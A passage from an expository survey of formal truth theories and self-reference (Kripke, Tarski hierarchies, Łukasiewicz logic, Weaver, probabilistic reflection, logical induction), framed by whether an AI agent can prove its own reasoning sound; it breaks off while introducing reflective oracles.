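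Yet in 1950 Andrzej Mostowski found a formula of GB that satisfies the T-schema for every sentence of ZF. The formula holds of x when some class satisfies the clauses up to the depth of x and contains x. In GB, one can build the class for depth k + 1 from the class for depth k, and so reach the depth of any given sentence in finitely many steps. But GB cannot prove that such a class exists for every k, because the proof would need induction on a formula that quantifies over classes, which GB does not provide. So GB cannot even prove that all axioms of ZF are true in Mostowski's sense. If one adds as an axiom that such a class exists for every k, the resulting theory proves that all theorems of ZF are true and that ZF is consistent.

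### When a truth predicate proves nothing new

A designer who adds True to an agent's language may want to know whether this commits the agent to new claims about numbers. Logicians call an extension of a theory conservative if it proves no new sentences in the old language.

Adding the T-schema for L to PA is conservative. Suppose a proof uses the instances for φ₁, …, φₖ. Replace True(x) throughout the proof by

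(x = ⌜φ₁⌝ ∧ φ₁) ∨ … ∨ (x = ⌜φₖ⌝ ∧ φₖ).

PA proves all the instances used, so it also proves the conclusion if the conclusion does not contain True. This works even if the theory has induction axioms for formulas with True, since replacing True turns them into ordinary induction axioms.

No finite list can replace True in the compositional clauses, because each clause covers infinitely many sentences. Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan nevertheless proved in 1981 that the clauses are essentially conservative too. *Satisfaction classes in nonstandard models of first-order arithmetic* (Engström, 2002) gives a detailed proof of their central result. A countable non-standard model of PA can have a predicate that satisfies the clauses if and only if the model is "recursively saturated", which requires it to contain many kinds of non-standard elements.

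Conservativity follows because every countable model of PA has a countable recursively saturated extension that makes the same arithmetical sentences true. If PA does not prove an arithmetical sentence φ, then φ is false in some countable model of PA. It is also false in that model's saturated extension, which can be given a truth predicate satisfying the clauses. So PA with the clauses does not prove φ either.

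Such a predicate can behave strangely in a non-standard model. Enayat describes cases in which φ is true, but forming φ ∨ φ, then joining that sentence to itself by "or", and so on, produces a false sentence after an "infinitely large" number of steps. The clauses guarantee that each single step preserves truth, but proving that any number of steps preserves it requires induction on a formula that contains True.

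### When it proves consistency

With induction for formulas that contain True, an agent can prove PA consistent. It shows that all axioms of PA are true and that the rules of proof preserve truth. It then concludes, by induction on the length of proofs, that every theorem is true. But 0 = 0′ is not true by the clause for equations, so PA does not prove it.

Weaker additions can have the same effect. Wcisło and Łełyk, in *Strong and Weak Truth Principles*, survey what they call the Tarski boundary between weak and strong theories of truth. Enayat collects results for PA in the 2025 paper and corresponding results for ZF in the 2026 one. The table shows what follows when each principle is added to the clauses:

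| Principle added to the clauses | Over PA | Over ZF |
|---|---|---|
| All axioms of the theory are true | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Whatever follows logically from truths is true | Consistency of PA | Nothing new |
| Every true disjunction, however long, has a true part | Consistency of PA | Nothing new |
| Induction on the natural numbers for all formulas with True | Consistency of PA | Nothing new |
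| All theorems of the theory are true | Consistency of PA | Consistency of ZF |

PA and ZF are different cases because each has infinitely many axioms. In PA these are the induction axioms. φ(k) follows by logic alone from φ(0), φ(0) → φ(1), and so on up to φ(k − 1) → φ(k). So if whatever follows from truths is true, every induction axiom is true, and therefore so is every theorem of PA.

ZF has infinitely many axioms about which sets exist, and logic alone does not show that these axioms are true. Any one proof uses only finitely many of them. By a theorem of Richard Montague, any finite number of statements have the same truth values in some set-sized level of the universe as in the whole universe. We can then interpret True as truth in that level. This interpretation satisfies the clauses and, because the level is a set, allows induction on formulas with True, so adding such induction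 to ZF is conservative. But the level need not satisfy all the axioms of ZF, so we cannot conclude that they are all true.

Two principles that are harmless separately can be strong together. Adding only "all axioms of ZF are true" or only "whatever follows logically from truths is true" lets us prove nothing new, but adding both lets us prove that all theorems of ZF are true and that ZF is consistent.

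The 2026 paper finds another such pair. Separation axioms say that the members of a set that satisfy a formula form a set. Logicians already knew that allowing True in these formulas is conservative. Collection axioms say that if each member of a set is related to something, one set contains a suitable object for each member. Enayat proves that allowing True in these axioms is also conservative. But if both kinds of axiom may contain True, the theory proves that some level of the universe is a model of ZF, which implies much more than consistency.

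Enayat also determines exactly what "all theorems are true" adds to ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice). It adds the soundness principles obtained by starting with ZFC, adding every statement "for all x, if the theory proves φ(x), then φ(x)", and repeating this any finite number of times, each time for the theory just obtained. The result for PA has the same form. Kotlarski claimed it in 1986, but half of his proof had a gap that others filled only decades later. Whether the ZFC result also holds for ZF without choice is open.

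An agent with such a truth theory can therefore prove that PA is sound, that PA plus this soundness principle is sound, and so on for any finite number of steps. But the Löbian obstacle remains if a helper uses the agent's whole theory, including the axioms for True.

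## Checking the claim against languages that contain their own truth predicate

The truth formulas for fragments of arithmetic don't cover every sentence of their own language, and Tarski's hierarchy needs a new truth predicate at every level. Other logicians kept one language with one truth predicate for all its sentences and gave up a different premise of Tarski's proof. Some gave up classical logic, others negation, and Weaver restricted both the logic and the T-schema.

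### Kripke's construction

Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, objected that a hierarchy of truth predicates doesn't fit the way people use "true". Suppose Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. In Tarski's hierarchy, a statement can only assess statements from lower levels, so at most one of these assertions can apply to the other. Yet we can often tell which is true. If Dean has also made one true statement about Watergate, Nixon's assertion is false, and if everything else Nixon said about Watergate is false too, Dean's assertion is true. Two agents that assess each other's reports could be in the same position.

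Kripke uses a single predicate True(x) that can be true of some sentences, false of others and undefined for the rest. He takes the rules for sentences without a truth value from Stephen Kleene:

- ¬φ is true if φ is false, and false if φ is true.
- φ ∧ χ is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one is false.
- φ ∨ χ ("φ or χ") is true if at least one part is true, and false if both are false.
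- ∀ works like a long "and", and ∃ like a long "or".

In all other cases the compound has no value. For example, if λ has no value, λ ∨ 0 = 0 is still true, but λ ∨ ¬λ has no value.

The construction starts with arithmetic and a predicate True that is undefined everywhere. At each stage, we evaluate as many sentences as we can. At the next stage, True holds of the sentences that came out true, fails for those that came out false, and remains undefined for the others. Here is what happens to four sentences, with a dash for "no value":

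| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | true | true | true | true |
| True(⌜0 = 0⌝) | – | true | true | true |
| ¬True(⌜True(⌜0 = 0′⌝)⌝) | – | – | true | true |
| λ, the liar sentence | – | – | – | – |

The first sentence doesn't contain True, so we can evaluate it immediately. This gives the second sentence a value at stage 1. The third gets a value only at stage 2, because True(⌜0 = 0′⌝) doesn't become false until stage 1. The liar sentence has the same value as ¬True(⌜λ⌝), so it can get a value at one stage only if it already had one at an earlier stage. Since it starts without a value, it never gets one.

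Once a sentence has a value, it keeps that value, because under Kleene's rules, filling gaps in True can only fill further gaps. We can therefore combine the results of all the finite stages into a stage ω. In the sequence 0 = 0, True(⌜0 = 0⌝), True(⌜True(⌜0 = 0⌝)⌝), and so on, each sentence gets its value one stage after the previous one, so "every sentence in this sequence is true" has no value at any finite stage but is true at stage ω.

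The process continues through further infinite stages until it reaches a fixed point, where evaluating the sentences again changes nothing. It must reach one because there are only countably many sentences and each can gain a value only once. At the fixed point, φ and True(⌜φ⌝) always have the same value or both have none, so the language contains its own truth predicate. The same method gives a satisfaction predicate, and the formula ¬Sat(x, x) has no value when applied to its own code.

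Tarski's proof fails here because True(⌜λ⌝) and ¬True(⌜λ⌝) both lack a value. However, the T-schema instance True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ has no value either, and neither does λ → λ. The schema holds only in the sense that its two sides either have the same value or both lack one.

A truth-teller, a sentence τ equivalent to True(⌜τ⌝), also gets no value in this process. But if we start with True holding of τ, the process reaches a different fixed point, in which τ is true. We could equally make τ false. We can't do this for λ, because if λ had a value in a fixed point, True(⌜λ⌝) would have the same value and λ the opposite one. Kripke calls a sentence ungrounded if it has no value in the smallest fixed point, and paradoxical if it has none in any fixed point. The truth-teller is therefore ungrounded but not paradoxical.

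In the smallest fixed point, the sentence "every arithmetical sentence that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves is true" is true. If the proofs may also use True, the evaluation rules matter, because classical logic proves λ ∨ ¬λ, which has no value under Kleene's rules. As an alternative, Kripke considers Bas van Fraassen's supervaluations, which count a sentence as true if it is classically true however one fills the gaps in True. Every theorem of classical first-order logic is then true, including those that contain True, such as λ ∨ ¬λ, even though neither λ nor ¬λ is true. The language also has a true sentence stating that all these theorems are true.

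Rogers held that no language can state its own soundness, and this sentence is a counterexample for first-order logic. But Kripke's construction determines which sentences are true, not which ones an agent can prove.

### What Kripke's language cannot express

Anyone who follows the construction concludes that the liar sentence is not true. But the formula that should express this conclusion in the language, ¬True(⌜λ⌝), has no truth value. Kripke acknowledged this problem. The construction itself takes place in a metalanguage, and he wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

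Suppose that for every formula ψ(x), a language has a sentence θ that is true exactly when ψ(⌜θ⌝) is true. Whatever its logic, the language cannot define untruth, though it may be able to define truth. If some formula were true of exactly the sentences that are not true, the θ for that formula would be true exactly when it was not true. This argument doesn't require the language to have negation or each of its sentences to have a truth value. The semantic map S for Kripke's language takes each sentence to "true", "false" or "no value". The language can express that S takes a sentence to "true", but it cannot express S completely.

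One of Kripke's two replies is that his construction describes ordinary language before anyone reflects on how "true" works. Terms such as "ungrounded" and "paradoxical" come from philosophers who have reflected on it, and he accepts that these terms belong to a metalanguage. This reply is less helpful to a designer who wants the agent to reflect on its own semantics.

The other reply is to "close off" the predicate by making True false of every sentence that it was not true of at the fixed point. Then ¬True(⌜λ⌝) is true, and the agent can state that λ was not true at the fixed point. But the new language is classical, so Tarski's theorem applies to it. Since λ is equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝), λ is now true, although True does not hold of it. The predicate expresses truth in the old language, and expressing truth in the new language again requires a metalanguage. The T-schema still holds for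 every sentence that had a value at the fixed point.

*On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* (Wintein, 2011) gives conditions under which a language can contain predicates for truth, falsity and the lack of a value. A language with arithmetic and Kleene's "or" cannot meet these conditions, because "x is false or has no value" would define untruth.

### How complex Kripke's truth predicate is

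Kripke's language can express its own truth predicate, but no program can compute which sentences the predicate applies to. The language's true sentences include all truths of arithmetic, and the set of those truths lies beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. To measure the complexity of the full set of true sentences, logicians use formulas that quantify over sets of numbers as well as numbers. A Π¹₁ formula is an arithmetical formula preceded by "for every set of numbers", and a Σ¹₁ formula is one preceded by "there is a set of numbers".

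John Burgess proved that the smallest fixed point is Π¹₁-complete, as Speranski (2017) reports in *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth*. This means that the set of its true sentences is Π¹₁ and that a program with access to this set could decide any other Π¹₁ set. For example, it could determine whether a computable ordering of the numbers contains an infinite descending sequence. The construction runs through every infinite ordinal that a program can describe and stops at the first ordinal that no program can describe.

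This complexity also limits axioms. Speranski notes that no set of axioms that a program can list determines this interpretation of True uniquely.

A different treatment of gaps can make the complexity depend on how one codes formulas. Under the "weak" Kleene rules, a compound has no value whenever one of its parts has none, and only some codings give a Π¹₁-complete set. Speranski shows that adding a subtraction symbol to arithmetic removes this dependence. According to Kremer, the sets of truths that Burgess studied range from Π¹₁ or Σ¹₁ up to the next level, where formulas have two alternating quantifiers over sets.

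### Myhill's language without negation

Like the Σ₁ formulas of arithmetic, some much simpler languages can define their own truth because they lack negation. John Myhill described one in a 1950 paper, which Bartlett (1992) reprinted in *Reflexivity*.

The language has a symbol for a computable function Φ(x, y, z), due to Rózsa Péter. For every primitive recursive function f of two variables, there is a number k such that f(y, z) = Φ(k, y, z) for all y and z. Primitive recursive functions are those a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. The sentences of the language are equations between particular numbers or values of Φ, and the sentences formed by replacing numbers in such equations with variables bound by ∃. The language has no ¬, → or ∀.

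In this language, every true sentence is provable. One can verify a true equation by calculation, and a true ∃ sentence by finding an example. A program can therefore list the true sentences, and Myhill uses the fact that a primitive recursive function can do so as well. So for some fixed number k, the codes of the true sentences are Φ(k, 0, 0), Φ(k, 1, 0), Φ(k, 2, 0), and so on. The formula

True(x): ∃y x = Φ(k, y, 0)

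defines truth for the whole language.

Unlike the even-odd counterexample to Rogers's claim, this one needs no special coding. The language can also define substitution, so it has diagonal sentences. Truth in it is undecidable, because for some other number j, the formula ∃y x = Φ(j, y, 0) defines the halting set K. The only premise of Tarski's proof that fails here is that the language has negation.

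However, an agent that uses Myhill's language gains little from being able to define truth for it, because the agent still cannot state that its proofs are sound. That statement, "Whatever L proves is true", requires "for all" and "if … then", and the language has neither.

### Independence-friendly logic

Hintikka's independence-friendly logic has "for all" and still defines its own truth. It adds to first-order logic a notation for a quantifier that does not depend on an earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* explains it with a game between two players. For the ordinary sentence ∀x∃y x = y, player 1 chooses x, and player 2 then chooses y and wins if the two are equal. Player 2 can always win by copying player 1's choice. In

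∀x(∃y/∀x) x = y,

the slash means that player 2 must choose y without knowing x.

A sentence is true if player 2 has a winning strategy and false if player 1 has one. If the domain contains exactly two objects, neither player has a winning strategy for the second sentence, because whichever object one player chooses, the other might choose the one that makes that player lose. The sentence is therefore neither true nor false.

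A strategy is a function from the choices a player knows about to that player's next choice, so a sentence of this logic is true if certain functions exist. The logic has exactly the same expressive power as formulas that begin with "there are sets or functions such that" and continue in first-order logic. It can therefore define arithmetical truth over the natural numbers as set theory does, with "some set satisfies Tarski's clauses and contains x".

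The same method covers sentences of the form ∃X ψ(X), which begin with "there is a set X". Such a sentence is true if and only if there are two sets, X and T, such that T satisfies Tarski's clauses for arithmetic with an extra symbol for X, and T contains ψ. This condition also begins with "there are sets", so the logic can express it and can thus define truth for all of its own sentences.

The negation in this logic swaps the roles of the players, so the negation of φ is true if φ is false. It doesn't express the weaker claim that φ is not true, which means only that player 2 has no winning strategy. The liar sentence built with this negation is neither true nor false. Hintikka also considered extending the logic with a second negation that does mean "not true", but the extended logic cannot define its own truth.

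*Who is afraid of Alfred Tarski?* attributes Tarski's result to a circularity in ordinary logic, where the quantifiers in an attempted truth definition depend on the quantifiers in the sentences it is about. Hintikka's independence-friendly logic can remove this dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Tarski's truth definitions gives a simpler explanation, which is that Hintikka's logic escapes the result for the same reason as Levy's Σₙ formulas for set theory, because the negation of a formula may lie outside the class. This explanation is supported by the fact that the logic loses its truth definition when it is extended to include those negations.

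Because of the logic's extra expressive power, no program can list all its valid sentences, as one can for first-order logic. The logic has a sentence that is true in exactly the infinite domains. Joining it by "or" to an ordinary first-order sentence χ gives a sentence that is valid exactly if χ is true in all finite domains. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list the sentences χ with this property. Hintikka replied that understanding a sentence requires knowing what things are like when it is true, not when it is logically true. This defends the logic as a language, but an agent that reasons in it will still have incomplete rules of proof.

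### Infinitely many truth values

Kripke's language doesn't make every instance of the T-schema true. A logic due to Jan Łukasiewicz handles the liar sentence better by giving sentences values from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The value of ¬φ is 1 minus the value of φ. A conditional φ → χ has value 1 if χ is at least as true as φ, and otherwise its value is 1 minus the difference between them. For example, if φ has value 0.8 and χ has value 0.5, the conditional has value 0.7.

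If the liar sentence λ has value v, then v = 1 − v, so v is ½. This value is a degree of truth, not a probability that λ is true. Since True(⌜λ⌝) also has value ½, the T-schema instance True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ has value 1. The language still has self-reference, negation and the T-schema, and the only thing it lacks is classical logic.

Smith (2010) shows in *Curry's paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field* that the three values 0, ½ and 1 are not enough. Take a sentence γ equivalent to True(⌜γ⌝) → λ, where λ has the value ½. If γ has the value g, then g = 1 − g + ½, so g must be ¾. A sentence δ equivalent to True(⌜δ⌝) → γ then needs the value ⅞. Repeating the construction always requires a new value, so no finite set of values is enough.

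If all real numbers from 0 to 1 are allowed as truth values, the method works for languages without quantifiers. Smith describes Hartry Field's theorem that one can add a truth predicate to such a language without changing the value of any sentence that doesn't contain the predicate. But the method fails for languages with quantifiers, which an agent needs to state that all its theorems are true.

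The counterexample uses a "strong" conjunction, whose value is the sum of the values of its two parts minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. It also uses a sentence ρ that is equivalent to "for some n, ρₙ is not true", where ρₙ is n copies of ρ joined by this conjunction.

1. Suppose ρ has value 1. Then every ρₙ has value 1, so "some ρₙ is not true" has value 0, and so does ρ.
2. Suppose ρ has a value below 1, say 0.9. Then ρ₂ has value 0.8, ρ₃ has 0.7, and ρ₁₀ has 0. So "some ρₙ is not true" has value 1, and so does ρ.

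Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no assignment of values works over the ordinary natural numbers. In *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, Restall (1995) proved the corresponding result for theories, which is that adding the T-schema to arithmetic in this logic makes the theory ω-inconsistent. This means that for some formula A(x), the theory proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on for each particular number, but also proves that A fails for some number. Such a theory can be consistent, but it cannot be true of the ordinary natural numbers.

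Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson also studied this combination in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic* (2000). Smith reports that they derived an outright contradiction by adding two assumptions. One is that True commutes with the connectives, so that, for instance, ¬φ is true to the degree that φ is not. The other is that induction applies to formulas containing True.

Reinterpreting "for all" doesn't solve the problem. Fjellstad and Olsen (2020), in *IKTω and Łukasiewicz-Models*, treat it as an infinite strong conjunction and show that the resulting models still cannot have a truth predicate that makes φ and True(⌜φ⌝) interchangeable. A simple example is a sentence σ equivalent to ¬∀x True(⌜σ⌝), where the quantifier binds nothing. If σ has value 1, the infinite conjunction has value 1, so σ has value 0. If σ has any lower value, the infinite conjunction has value 0, so σ has value 1.

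*Infinitesimally False*, a post on LessWrong, proposes adding truth values infinitely close to 1. If quantifiers range only up to some infinitely large number N, ρ can have the value 1 − 1/(N + 1). The conjunction of N copies of ρ then has value 1/(N + 1), and the two sides of the equivalence agree. The post doesn't prove that this works in general, and it warns that each such theory may express truth only for theories with a smaller N, which would bring back a hierarchy. One of its authors suggests that a language able to describe its own semantics could help people interpret what AI systems are thinking about.

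Smith also objects that nobody has explained what the intermediate values mean. The post answers that they can represent vagueness, as when one box is small to a greater degree than another. It is less clear why the liar sentence should be true to some degree. The argument against defining untruth also shows that the language still cannot define which of its sentences have a value below 1.

### Weaver's theory of meaningful sentences

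Because Weaver accepts the T-schema only for meaningful sentences, he needs axioms that determine when it applies. To intuitionistic logic he adds a predicate Meaningful(x) with the following axioms:

- A sentence formed with "and", "or", "if … then" or "not" is meaningful exactly if all its parts are.
- ∀xφ(x) and ∃xφ(x) are meaningful exactly if φ(x) is meaningful for every object.
- Any statement that a formula is meaningful is itself meaningful.

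The first axiom implies that λ ∨ (0 = 0) is meaningful only if λ is. But in Kripke's construction, this disjunction is true even though λ has no truth value.

Weaver also uses a predicate Assertible(x), which holds of a sentence if we are rationally compelled to affirm it. Meaningful instances of the axioms of intuitionistic logic are assertible, and so is anything derived from assertible sentences by the usual rules of proof. If φ(x) is assertible for each x in some set, then so is the statement that φ(x) holds for every x in that set. Every assertible sentence is meaningful, and so is every statement that something is assertible. Weaver accepts "capture", φ → Assertible(⌜φ⌝), for every meaningful sentence φ. He justifies it with the constructive view that a mathematical statement cannot be true until there are axioms that prove it.

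Weaver rejects "release", Assertible(⌜φ⌝) → φ, which is the factivity condition in Montague's theorem. We keep adding axioms to mathematics, and nothing outside mathematics guarantees that they will always be consistent. If we assumed that every compelling proof is correct, we would use this assumption in further proofs and then count those as compelling too. Weaver considers this circular, and the assumption leads to a contradiction by a version of the liar paradox.

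Let α be a sentence equivalent to Assertible(⌜α⌝) → 0 = 0′.

1. Suppose α is not assertible. Then the conditional holds, so α holds, and by capture α is assertible. This is a contradiction, so it is not the case that α is not assertible.
2. Suppose α is assertible. By capture, Assertible(⌜α⌝) is assertible too. Together with α, it yields 0 = 0′, so 0 = 0′ is assertible.

With release, line 2 would give 0 = 0′ itself, so α would not be assertible, contradicting line 1. Without release, the argument stops at "0 = 0′ is assertible if α is". In intuitionistic logic, line 1 doesn't imply that α is assertible.

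Weaver treats the liar sentence λ similarly. He holds that if φ is meaningful, then the T-schema instance True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ is assertible, and if φ is meaningless, then it is assertible that φ is not true. Suppose λ is meaningless. Then it is assertible that λ is not true, which is what λ states, so λ is assertible and therefore meaningful. So λ is not meaningless. But if λ is meaningful, its T-schema instance is assertible, and so is 0 = 0′. In classical logic, it follows from "λ is not meaningless" that λ is meaningful. This step is not valid in intuitionistic logic, so Weaver can leave open whether λ is meaningful. He calls the statement that λ is meaningful "anomalous", and maintains that we cannot sensibly ask whether λ is true until we know whether it is meaningful.

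Weaver reports proofs that this system is consistent. He also considers PA with the assertibility predicate alone. That theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. This resembles what an agent needs in order to rely on its own proofs. But without release, the agent cannot infer φ from "φ is assertible" inside the theory, so it has not proved the soundness schema. Weaver allows a rule that infers φ from a proof that φ is assertible, but only in special settings.

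The theory also leaves open which sentences are meaningful. The axioms specify how the meaningfulness of a compound depends on its parts, but they give no general test for sentences of the form True(⌜φ⌝). Kripke's examples suggest that a test based only on a sentence's form would fail. Suppose Jones's only statement about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. This is normally harmless, but it becomes paradoxical if Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly divided between true and false and he also asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Jones's statement is then true if and only if it is false. An agent might therefore need facts about the world to determine whether a sentence is paradoxical.

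Meaningful(x) expresses that a sentence has a meaning, while a meaning predicate Means(x, y) would also express what the meaning is. In ordinary arithmetic every sentence has a meaning, so Meaningful(x) would hold of both 0 = 0 and 0 = 0′, and a program could decide it by checking the sentence's grammar. If L had a meaning predicate, it could define Meaningful(x) as ∃y Means(x, y). But a language could contain Meaningful(x) and still be unable to express what its formulas mean.

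Weaver's theory has a relation Holds(x, y) that resembles satisfaction and comes closer to a meaning predicate. For a formula φ and an object n, Holds(⌜φ⌝, n) is equivalent to φ(n) whenever φ(n) is meaningful. Applying the formula ¬Holds(x, x) to its own code then causes no contradiction, because the theory doesn't settle whether the result is meaningful. An agent could use this relation to describe what its formulas are true of, but only where it can first establish that they are meaningful.

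## Allowing the agent probabilities instead of exact truth

An agent that cannot define which of its sentences are true may still express how confident it is in each of them. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved a theorem to this effect in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They kept classical logic and replaced the truth predicate with a symbol P for the agent's own probabilities. These probabilities measure how strongly the agent believes a sentence. The sentence is still either true or false, whereas Łukasiewicz's logic allows degrees of truth.

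The paper came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and an excerpt appeared in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

### A symbol for the agent's own probabilities

Let T be a consistent theory in a language L that includes arithmetic and can handle rational numbers. Let L′ be L with an added function symbol P. We write P(φ) for the probability the agent assigns to a sentence φ, and P(⌜φ⌝) for the term of L′ that the agent uses to refer to this probability.

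The agent's probabilities must be coherent. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that probabilities are coherent if a total weight of 1 can be distributed over the models of the language so that P(φ) is the combined weight of the models in which φ is true. For example, if three models have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and φ is true in the first and the last, then P(φ) is 0.7. Contradictions therefore get probability 0 and logical truths get probability 1. Because the agent accepts T, all the weight goes to models of T. In what follows, "certain" means "with probability 1".

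Coherence alone doesn't connect the symbol with the actual probabilities. A coherent agent could be certain of φ and also certain that P(⌜φ⌝) is not 1. To rule this out, one might require that, for all rational numbers a and b and every sentence φ of L′,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent probabilities meet this requirement. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1, which means "my probability for G is less than 1".

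1. Suppose P(G) < 1. By the left-to-right half of the requirement, the agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 1. This is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. Therefore P(G) = 1.
2. Since the agent is certain of G, it is certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 1. By the right-to-left half, P(G) < 1, which contradicts line 1.

The 2013 paper keeps only the left-to-right half, which it calls the reflection principle:

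if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.72, for instance, the agent is certain that P(⌜φ⌝) lies between 0.7 and 0.75, and also that it lies between 0.7199 and 0.7201. A weak converse follows. If the agent gives any positive probability to a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b, then P(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. If P(φ) were outside that range, the agent would be certain that P(⌜φ⌝) was outside it too.

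### What the agent believes about G

Line 1 uses only the reflection principle, so P(G) is still 1, and the agent is wrongly certain that P(⌜G⌝) is less than 1. But since P(G) lies between 0.99 and 2, the agent is also certain that P(⌜G⌝) is greater than 0.99, and by the same reasoning greater than 0.999, 0.9999 and so on. In a set of models with total probability 1, P(⌜G⌝) therefore stands for 1 minus an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n. The agent's error about its own probability is thus smaller than any positive rational number.

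*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the LessWrong post announcing the theorem, uses a lower threshold. Let H be the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P(H) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of this and therefore certain of H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) must be 0.3.

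There is no contradiction at this value, because every open interval around 0.3 contains numbers on both sides of it. The reflection principle therefore doesn't settle whether P(⌜H⌝) is slightly below 0.3. The agent assigns probability 0.3 to P(⌜H⌝) being slightly below 0.3, and probability 0.7 to it being 0.3 or slightly more. It is still certain that P(⌜H⌝) is between 0.2999 and 0.30001.

### The fixed-point proof

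The case of H alone illustrates why suitable probabilities exist. If the agent's actual probability for H is x, and it knows every open interval that contains x, then the probability y it should give H is 1 when x < 0.3, 0 when x > 0.3, and anything from 0 to 1 when x = 0.3. The graph of y against x is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at x = 0.3, and a horizontal line at height 0. The vertical part crosses the diagonal y = x at 0.3, so 0.3 is a suitable probability for H. If the agent knew x exactly, the vertical part would disappear and the graph would jump over the diagonal.

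The full proof does the same for all sentences of L′ at once.

1. Let A be the set of all coherent probability functions that give T probability 1. A is non-empty because T has a model. It is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. It is also compact, so every sequence of members has a subsequence that converges to a member.
2. For each Q in A, let f(Q) be the set of all members of A that are certain of every statement a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b for which a < Q(φ) < b. This set is non-empty, because we can take a model of T and let the symbol P stand for Q. It is convex, because an average of functions that are certain of a statement is certain of it too.
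3. Suppose that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, that each Rₙ is in f(Qₙ), and that R₁, R₂, … converge to R. If a < Q(φ) < b, then a < Qₙ(φ) < b from some n on, because the interval is open. From then on Rₙ is certain that a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, and so is the limit R. Therefore R is in f(Q).
4. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a function Q that is in f(Q). This Q satisfies the reflection principle.

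Step 3 would fail if exact knowledge were required. If Qₙ(φ) is 0.3 − 1/n, every Rₙ can assign probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜φ⌝) is below 0.3. The limit R then also assigns it probability 1, although Q(φ) is exactly 0.3.

### Limits of the theorem

The proof doesn't show how to compute the probabilities. A commenter under the announcement also objected that the paper adds P as a new symbol instead of defining it in L. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* takes up this problem, again using Kakutani's theorem, by looking for probabilities that a formula of the original language defines and that are reflective about that formula. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce approximations that converge on the right value, though it may never be able to determine how close they are.

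The agent also cannot be certain of the reflection principle as a general law. If it were, and also knew that its probabilities were coherent, it could repeat the argument in line 1 and become certain that P(⌜G⌝) = 1. It would then be certain that G is false, although P(G) is 1. The *Walkthrough* notes that weaker principles might avoid this, but nobody had yet found a useful one that the agent could be certain of.

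*How to express self-referential probability* applies Kripke's construction instead. Some sentences then get only a range of probabilities, which may be the whole range from 0 to 1. One can then state without contradiction that the agent knows its own probabilities, if one uses a truth predicate. The condition "if P(⌜φ⌝) > a" becomes "if it is true that P(⌜φ⌝) > a", and paradoxical sentences don't meet the new condition.

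### Prices for self-referential sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives every sentence a probability and revises it each day. The paper treats the probability of φ on day n as the price of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually releases theorems, say those of Peano arithmetic (PA). The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a program can generate in polynomial time earns unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

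*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares in a sentence had value only once someone proved it, the prices would measure provability. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that is propositionally consistent with the theorems released so far. People disagree about whether this already presupposes a semantics. In the limit, the prices of φ and ¬φ add up to 1 even if PA proves neither.

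Because a program computes the prices, arithmetic can define them without a new symbol. For each day n, the diagonal lemma then gives a sentence χₙ equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is less than 0.8". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) reports that these prices converge to 0.8.

Suppose the price were 0.7 on infinitely many of these days. On each of them χₙ would be true, and the theorem prover would eventually confirm it by computing the price. A trader could buy one share at a time, wait for it to pay, and gain 30 cents each time. If the price were 0.9 infinitely often, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could profit by selling. But traders cannot exploit prices that are very close to 0.8, because their orders must change continuously with the price, so they can't buy at full volume just below 0.8 and sell at full volume just above it.

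The price on each day is a definite number, so χₙ is either true or false, and the agent can find out which later. The 2017 paper compares this to a brain scanner that checks whether your confidence in a claim is below 80%. Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you can't predict the scanner's result, and you think it about 80% likely that the scanner will show the claim to be true.

Logical inductors also satisfy an approximate reflection principle. If the probability an inductor assigns to a sentence lies inside an interval by a small margin, the inductor is nearly certain of this. The margin and the doubt both shrink towards zero over time. In the 2013 theorem, the error is infinitesimal from the start, but no program computes the probabilities.

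### Oracles that answer at random

An agent may also need to predict programs that try to predict it. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would have chosen differently.

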